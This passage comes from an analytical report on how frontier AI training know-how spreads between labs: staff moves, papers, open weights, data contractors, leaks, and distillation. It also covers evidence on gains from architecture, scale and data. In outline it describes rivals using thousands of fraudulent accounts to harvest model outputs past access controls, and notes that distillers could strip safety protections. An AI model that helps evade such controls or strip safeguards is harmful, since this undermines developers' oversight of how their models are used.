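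Other places give employers more control over departing staff. In China, employers can bar senior staff and others with access to secrets from joining competitors for up to two years if they pay them during that time. English courts enforce non-compete agreements that they consider reasonable, and in April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year. These agreements can protect know-how even when nobody has stolen files, because the field moves quickly and a researcher who has spent a year away will have less to tell a new employer.

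## How does training know-how reach rivals?

Most training know-how leaves a laboratory legally. Engineers change jobs, researchers publish papers, and rival teams work out how to do something once they know it is possible. Rivals also learn from shared suppliers, accidental leaks and theft, and by training their own models on the answers of better ones. Ideas can spread within weeks, but skill in running thousands of chips spreads mainly when the people who have it change jobs.

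### People who change jobs

In the interview *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the podcaster Shawn Wang said that unpublished ideas get out when people who once studied or worked together talk at San Francisco parties. They can share an idea or warn each other about a dead end. A new employee can also bring the outline of a training recipe, along with the judgement and experience that papers leave out.

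Researchers who leave a lab to start a company can quickly use what they learned there. Two of the researchers behind Meta's LLaMA models helped start Mistral in April 2023. That September, Mistral released a 7-billion-parameter model that beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every test Mistral reported. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after working on GPT-3, but Anthropic did not match GPT-4 until March 2024, a year after its release. Wang's co-host, Alessio Fanelli, took this delay as a sign of how fast OpenAI had kept learning after the founders left. Anthropic also had less money for chips at the time, so the delay doesn't show that the founders' knowledge was out of date.

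SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff over two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. If ten people know how a method works and each independently has an 80% chance of staying for two years, the chance that all ten stay is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At OpenAI's rate it is about 2%. These numbers exaggerate the risk from departures because some people who leave never join a competitor, but they also leave out what researchers tell people from rival labs at parties.

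Competition for staff intensified sharply in June 2025, when Meta began recruiting for a new superintelligence group. Seven of the first eleven people it announced came from OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One recruit, Trapit Bansal, had worked on the reinforcement learning behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek had already published a paper describing a similar method, so Meta was presumably paying more for judgement and experience than for the basic idea.

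Researchers also return to laboratories they have left. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, and returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Noam Shazeer moved from Google to OpenAI the same year. Such moves make it hard for any American laboratory to keep the broad outline of its methods from the others for long. Chinese laboratories hire from a largely separate pool of researchers, so they probably depend more on the other routes.

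### Papers, open weights and rediscovery

Papers mostly give rivals a model's architecture and the main steps of its training recipe. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, took most of the design of its Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3 and released the model in July 2025, less than seven months after DeepSeek published its report on V3. Papers from closed laboratories are less useful to rivals because the companies now delay or block the ones that would help a rival most.

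Open weights also save a rival much of the training. In March 2026 Cursor, an American coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without at first mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Developers found Kimi's name in the software's responses and Cursor confirmed it, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from Kimi and the rest from its own training.

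A rival can also find a method independently, which is much easier once a competitor has shown that it works, as with reasoning models.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI published no technical recipe and showed customers only a summary of the reasoning. It gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning.

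Even so, the announcement narrowed the search considerably.

| Question | What o1's announcement revealed | What DeepSeek had to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What kind of training? | Large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning | Which algorithm to use and how to keep it stable |
| Does more compute help? | Yes, both in training and when answering | How much it needed, and how good the starting model had to be |
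| What does the reasoning look like? | A few full examples, in which the model corrects itself | Whether a model can learn this without demonstrations |
| What should earn a reward? | Nothing specific | That checking the final answer and the format was enough |
| What fails? | Nothing | That scoring each step and searching through possible answers did not pay off |

The information in the last row would have helped outsiders a lot. In 2023 OpenAI published research on scoring each step of a solution, and many people guessed that o1 relied on this or on some kind of search. DeepSeek tried both and then dropped them, so old papers and rumours may have wasted some of its time as well as saving some.

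DeepSeek's working method used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, which its researchers had published in February 2024. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns one point. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to judge the intermediate steps or show the model how to reason.

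DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its pre-trained V3 model. During training, the share of AIME problems it solved rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it learned to check its work. The answers also mixed languages and were hard to read. For the final R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, against 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December.

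DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI announced o1, and released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement. Alibaba and Google had also shown reasoning models by the end of December. Moonshot published Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, and its researchers, like DeepSeek's, had decided against scoring individual reasoning steps and against using search. Since the two teams arrived at such similar designs separately, the remaining details were probably not very hard to find.

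Other secrets may last longer than 130 days. DeepSeek already had a strong base model and a suitable algorithm, and a laboratory without them would have taken longer. OpenAI's lead was also longer if measured from when it found the method, since the press was reporting on a reasoning breakthrough there in November 2023. Secrecy seems to have protected OpenAI better before the launch than after it, because rivals learned from the launch what to look for.

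### Data contractors

Laboratories buy worked examples, graded answers and reinforcement learning tasks from outside companies, which recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers to write them. By 2025 each of the leading laboratories was spending roughly $1 billion a year on such data, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025). These companies see which skills a laboratory wants to improve and how it grades work, so they can carry knowledge about data and parts of the training recipe to other customers, even if they never resell the examples.

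*The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to stop working with Scale AI, a large data supplier, after Meta invested in it in June 2025. Google was concerned about leakage, according to the report.

Some American contractors also sell to Chinese laboratories. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The estimate is uncertain because, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, it came from two entrepreneurs in the business who relied on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Chinese laboratories accounted for about 2% of revenue at Mercor, one of the best-known contractors, in the second quarter of 2026, according to the same newsletter.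 Mercor nevertheless plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Mercor also suffered a security breach. In late March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. A gang called Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and posted samples of what looked like internal messages and videos of contractors at work.

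It is still unclear whether rivals could learn any training methods from the stolen files. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the files were allegedly on sale for $1 million, less than the $1.5 million Mercor pays its contractors every day. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). By July, Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026). This suggests that investors did not expect the breach to drive most customers away.

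### Leaks and theft

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool, by releasing a file that let anyone reconstruct it. Within hours people had copied the code to several public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error.

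Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak included about 500,000 lines of code in 1,900 files, but no model weights. The code was for the "harness", the software that gives the model instructions and lets it use other tools. Part of Claude Code's quality comes from the harness, so competitors could learn something useful about building products, but much less about how Anthropic trains Claude.

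Other leaks have exposed a model's architecture or weights. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design in March 2023, but in June the programmer George Hotz described it on Wang's podcast as a mixture of experts. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In these cases the secrets spread from a few people to the public within days, and no court could make them secret again.

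Deliberate theft can transfer more know-how, as when Linwei Ding took files about Google's data centres. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal forum in 2023 where OpenAI staff discussed their work. But a thief gets only what existed at the time of the theft. Fanelli argued that someone who stole GPT-4's weights would already be two years behind by the time they got the model running, because OpenAI had finished training it in 2022. Serving it to many customers would also take a large number of chips. Both obstacles matter less to a government that wants one capable model for a specific purpose, such as hacking.

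### How distillation works

Distillation lets a rival benefit from a laboratory's know-how without learning it. The rival sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to reproduce the answers.

In the original version, described by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. For each token, the training algorithm tries to reduce

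loss = −Σ p log q

Here p is the teacher's probability for a possible next token, q is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose the teacher gives "river" 70%, "stream" 20% and "road" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 25% and 25%. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.90. It falls to 0.80, the lowest possible value here, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

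Companies that sell access to a closed model don't usually reveal all these probabilities. A rival sees only the text, so the loss for each token becomes −log q for the token the teacher wrote. If that token is "river", the loss is 0.69, and if it is "road", 1.39. Averaged over many answers, the loss is still 0.90, so the student can in principle learn the same thing but needs more examples. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for this practice. The practice includes everyday tasks such as using a strong model to clean up existing text.

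The student model can quickly learn a style, a format or a way of approaching problems, especially if it already has the underlying knowledge from pre-training. It learns much less about subjects that the questions don't cover. It also learns only from situations the teacher model encountered, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

### How close students get

For the R1 report, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1, and another with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps.

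| Test | R1, the teacher | Student trained on R1's answers | Same model with its own reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 |

The distilled model came within ten points of R1, which is about twenty times its size, on every test, and it beat the copy trained with reinforcement learning instead. But it was trained on R1's complete reasoning, and rivals can't normally get the complete reasoning of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The reinforcement learning result was also far from the best possible. Two months later, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size that scored 79.5% on AIME after more extensive reinforcement learning.

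A student model may need few examples. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a similar Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised the model's score on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, from 27% to 50%. Making the model think for longer raised its score to 57%, one problem short of the Gemini model's 60%. Google later stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning. Lambert thinks this was probably because Google feared distillation.

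Earlier experiments were less encouraging for imitators. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had learned ChatGPT's style, but they had barely improved on tests of factual knowledge and other skills that the training examples did not cover. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding examples.

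A better teacher model doesn't always produce a better student model. The OpenThoughts project, an open effort to build reasoning data, found in 2025 that students trained on QwQ-32B's answers did better than those trained on R1's, although R1 itself scored higher than QwQ-32B on the same tests. Anyone who distils a model therefore still needs research skill to choose the questions, the teacher and the answers worth keeping.

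### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about DeepSeek soon after R1 came out. On 12 February 2026, it sent the US House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said it had found new methods designed to get around its defences.

Eleven days later, Anthropic published a much more detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company, which does not sell access to Claude in China, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about writing software and using tools. Moonshot had more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the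 reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers for use in reinforcement learning.

Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish the underlying records. In written testimony to the House committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood said that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

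Reuters later found signs of a broader practice. Its journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output to train Chinese models (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation about R1 in the version of its report that *Nature* published in September 2025. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that its pre-training web pages contained many of them. The Fudan University article accuses American companies of a double standard, noting that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained well-known early models on the output of OpenAI's systems and that Anthropic itself had trained on pirated books. These comparisons make Anthropic look inconsistent, but they don't show that its figures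 are wrong.

### How much does distillation explain?

Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells access to Claude and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. Lambert, whose own work relies on synthetic data, thinks the effect is real but smaller than Anthropic claims.

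Lambert estimates that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, so Moonshot and MiniMax together would have received 150 to 400 billion. The equivalent training set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion, so that many tokens could have made a meaningful difference to their post-training. By the same estimate, DeepSeek got at most about 4 billion, and Lambert expects the benefit to its next model to be negligible. Even 400 billion tokens would cost only $10 million at $25 per million, the price Anthropic then charged for output from its best public model. That is 1% of what a leading laboratory spends on human-made data in a year, so the tokens would appeal to a company with limited funds.

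The main reason for doubt is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, which a teacher model can't make for it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American company Zyphra, argues that distilled examples mostly give a model a good starting point. The harder work is building varied tasks and scoring them in ways the model can't cheat. R1-Zero supports this, since DeepSeek gave it no examples of reasoning during reinforcement learning. The developer also compares distillation to American companies paying experts to write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could also pay experts at home, but using Claude costs them less.

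A teacher is probably more valuable for longer tasks than this argument implies. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so a model can start from scratch and still find some right answers. If a task takes hours and hundreds of steps, a weak model may never succeed and so has nothing to learn from. Good examples would get it started. Anthropic says that MiniMax and Moonshot targeted tasks such as agentic coding, which are of this kind. It also says that distillers collect tasks for reinforcement learning as well as answers, and those tasks would help with one of the bottlenecks that the Zyphra developer describes.

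Distillation therefore seems to save followers time and money, and the savings may be large for particular skills. It doesn't explain DeepSeek's architecture or Chinese teams' ability to run reinforcement learning at scale. Lambert adds that a student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus, and he attributes this to good distillation inside the company.

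### Countermeasures and the law

Laboratories defend against distillation by showing a summary instead of the model's full reasoning, limiting how much each customer can use, checking identities, and looking for many accounts that ask similar questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun sharing information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In October 2026 Anthropic further restricted access to reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). These measures make distillation harder, but a company that sells answers to millions of customers can't be sure that none of them will train on those answers.

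The legal position is uncertain, and the Fudan University article notes that no clear precedent exists. The leading companies' terms of service forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, so customers who do this may breach their contract. But collecting damages from a company in China would be difficult, and someone who downloads a public collection of answers may never have accepted the terms. Lambert says the companies have taken no action against smaller model builders.

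Copyright does little to protect a model's answers, because American law protects only work with a human author, and OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. A trade secret claim would be stronger for hidden reasoning than for answers that the company shows to every customer. Using false identities to get around a ban might count as improper means, but the company would still have to identify the secret that the rival obtained.

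The US government has begun to treat large-scale distillation as a security problem. On 22 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The next day, a White House memo called for companies and agencies to share information and for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the memo warned that distillers could offer models that seem comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and could remove safety protections. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad.

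*The Distillation Panic* (Lambert, 2026) objects that the phrase "distillation attacks" lumps together a standard training method and the abuse of accounts. A law that made the same mistake could hurt American companies and universities that build on Chinese models or use synthetic data. The White House memo does say that legitimate distillation is an essential part of the industry. According to Zhou, by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation.

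The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the Commerce Department introduced a new rule in November, as American companies were also cutting off access to their models. The two restrictions may not hurt Chinese laboratories equally. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories without a large technology company's data. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing power would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

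## How much progress came from architecture and how much from scale?

Some methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so two laboratories can get very different benefits from the same published method. The transformer seems to be one of these methods. In experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), its advantage over the recurrent networks it replaced grew with the size of the run. If that growth continued up to the large models of 2023, the transformer explains most of the efficiency gains the researchers could account for. But the researchers used tiny models and did not test better training data, which may have mattered as much.

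### Fixed and growing gains

Researchers compare training methods by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs compute C, the new one needs C/f(C), where f(C) is the gain at that scale.

If f is always 2, the new method cuts a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP to 5 × 10¹⁷ and a run of 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³. If f is 2 at 10¹⁸ but doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, it reaches 128 at 10²⁴, and the new method needs only 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. A researcher who tried one method of each kind at 10¹⁸ FLOP would measure the same saving from both.

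### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated progress from the test results of about 230 language models dating from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

loss = A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, t is the model's publication date in years, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. In this formula, a year of progress has the same effect as increasing parameters and data by a certain percentage.

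Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, this trend means that better methods improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Developers also increased the compute they used about a million-fold over that period, and the researchers attribute 60–95% of the improvement to this increase. They estimate that the transformer itself improved performance as much as about 7 times more compute would have, with a range of 3 to 46 times.

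The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Ho later conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this assumption is clearly false, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### Testing one change at a time

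In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalising values before each layer | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87 |
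| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sines and cosines, as in 2017 | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function in the feed-forward network | GELU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | The 2017 schedule | Under 1.05 |

The gains shrank when Gundlach and colleagues combined them. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but the measured gain was only 1.33-fold. For the whole step from a recurrent network to a modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The parts of a system suit each other, so swapping a newer part for an older one does extra damage and makes the newer part look better than it is. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. For the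 same reason, a trick that helped a lot at one laboratory may help much less when an engineer takes it to another.

Some changes are hard to test on models this small, so the researchers took estimates for them from other papers: 2-fold for mixture of experts, up to 3-fold for better data and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these estimates, the total was still only about 76-fold.

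### A gain that grows with compute

The missing gains could come from methods that work better at larger scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) were the standard recurrent networks before 2017. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a better loss of 4.4. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017, the gap was about 77 times.

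The curves they fitted show why. They assumed that no model can get below a loss of 1.9, and described the rest of the loss as follows:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two formulas equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer:

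| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

By contrast, the modern and 2017-style transformers had nearly the same exponent. The newer components therefore gave a roughly fixed gain.

### Rebalancing parameters and data

The second method whose gain grew with scale was a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Since C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, recommended that a developer with ten times the compute use 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the tokens. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and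 tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each in this case, and trained a model, Chinchilla, to show it. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of his test models.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's team recommended about 20. Their fitted formula implies that a model with a better balance of parameters and training data could have matched GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules for dividing compute between parameters and data give similar results at the scale Kaplan tested, but the difference grows in larger runs.

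### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share of the total is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The transformer's share, for example, is log 352 / log 3,360 = 72%.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
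| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Fixed gains, including 2-fold for the mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 | 100% |

The transformer and the rebalancing together make up 88% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate, even though it covers about two more years.

These results imply that efficiency can appear to improve steadily without any new invention. If developers keep training the same kind of transformer on ever more compute, its efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to rise by about 63% a year. An outsider could easily mistake this for a series of secret discoveries.

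The first version of the paper, which went up to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, attributed 91% of the total gain to the two changes, according to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. It put that total at about 21,400-fold, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a developer who had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have gained only 155-fold.

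### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation spans at least five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold.

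The experiments also covered essentially one kind of LSTM, with a single layer because two layers did worse, and left out later recurrent designs such as xLSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the test passages were only 128 tokens long, and transformers tend to have a larger advantage on long texts, so the experiments may have understated that advantage.

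The gain from the mixture of experts may also grow with compute. Forethought cites two studies, one that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the gain increased with compute. That would give scale an even larger share of the total. It would also be another published gain, since Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google described the modern form in January 2017.

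### Better data

Since 2019, better data may have contributed more to progress than better architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han combined public model recipes from different years with public collections of training text. Switching from the 2019 GPT-2 recipe to the 2025 Olmo 2 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and switching from the 2019 text collection to the 2025 one gave a 12-fold gain. They measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different training texts aren't comparable.

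This doesn't contradict the large gain from the transformer, because GPT-2 already used it, but it suggests that the earlier estimate of at most 3-fold for data was too low, at least for small models. The joint improvement was again smaller than the product of the separate gains. It was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, instead of the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

Large models may benefit less from carefully selected text. They have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too, and strict filtering can leave too little text for a long training run. Forethought cites a study in which filtering became harmful once there was enough compute. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data or text written by experts, and laboratories now use both heavily.

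Neither set of experiments covers post-training. Ho thinks that better methods and data, including post-training, now bring a gain of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. At that rate, the gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be a million-fold, and their architectures look far too similar to explain it. He also points out that models improved in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little. Better data can explain that improvement more easily than scale can.

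DeepSeek's researchers say much the same about one of their own models. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), they describe many changes to the architecture but no new post-training algorithms. The important changes in post-training were all in how they made tasks and data.

### How similar are today's models?

Developers of open-weight models mostly borrow designs from each other. If architecture were still a major source of advantage, they would have a reason to keep their designs different. The table compares six large models from 2026, using the fact sheets in Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

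| Model | Developer | Parameters: total, and active per token | Layers that combine information across tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June) | Nvidia | 550 billion; 55 billion | 48 state-space, 12 full attention |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion; 104 billion | 69 linear attention, 24 full attention |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September) | DeepSeek | 552 billion, plus lookup tables; 8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing | 38 sparse attention with a sliding window, 2 sliding window only |
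| Muse Spark Open (October) | Meta | 816 billion; 42 billion | 46 sliding window, 16 full attention |
| Mistral Large 4 (October) | Mistral | 1 trillion; 52 billion | 72 sparse attention |
| Hy4 (November) | Tencent | 770 billion; 49 billion | 78 sparse attention |

All six use a mixture of experts and activate at most a tenth of their parameters for each token. They differ mainly in how they avoid the computation needed to compare every token with every other. In a sliding-window layer, each token can draw only on its recent neighbours. With sparse attention, a small scoring network selects some earlier tokens, often about 2,000, and the layer uses only those. State-space and linear-attention layers keep a running summary of fixed size, much as recurrent networks did. This takes little computation for long texts, but the summary loses details, so these models keep some attention layers that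 can look those details up.

Even the proportion of full-attention layers is often similar. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that full attention typically makes up about a quarter of the relevant layers in 2026 hybrids, and Kimi K3 is close to that at 26%. InclusionAI's larger successor to Ling 3.0 Flash is an exception, with full attention in only one layer out of eight.

Developers also copy specific inventions. Tencent, Mistral and Zhipu AI have all adopted versions of DeepSeek's sparse attention. Moonshot did the same in November, when it replaced the full-attention layers of Kimi K3 to make K3.1 Pro. Zhipu AI and the Korean company Upstage have used Moonshot's linear attention. The German-English model Soofi S copies the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano exactly, so only the data and training differ.

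Designs without attention remain rare. In September 2026, *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a count of 101 models in Raschka's gallery, listed only one, xLSTM 7B. However, the gallery can't show what closed laboratories use, and a design's popularity doesn't prove that it is the best. Developers may copy what works because trying something else at full scale is expensive.

### Could a secret architecture break the pattern?

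A closed laboratory could in principle have a design as far ahead of today's transformers as the transformer was of the LSTM. There is no good public evidence that any laboratory has one. The inventions developers published in 2026 mostly make models cheaper to run.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes one of the boldest changes to the transformer. Like the 2017 transformer, the model has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder lets each token draw only on earlier tokens. The decoder takes most of its keys and values from the encoder's final output, so most of the prompt can skip the decoder's full calculation. This nearly halves the compute needed to read a prompt, with similar performance. The model also stores about a quarter as much information per token in fast memory as the previous Flash model. These savings could give a company a cost advantage, but DeepSeek published the design and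 the weights.

Another example is the looped transformer, which runs some layers more than once to get more computation from the same parameters. Nanbeige released one in July that runs all 22 of its layers twice. Nvidia followed with a small one in October, and in November Zhipu AI used the idea in GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters. An idea that spreads from small models to a very large one in four months is unlikely to stay exclusive to one lab for long once someone has published it.

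A laboratory might keep a discovery to itself longer if the discovery only helps at very large scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some important methods may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small experiments, so only a developer with a lot of compute would find out that they work. Forethought argues that such a discovery is harder to keep in the long run, because its advantage becomes more obvious as everyone's compute grows. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

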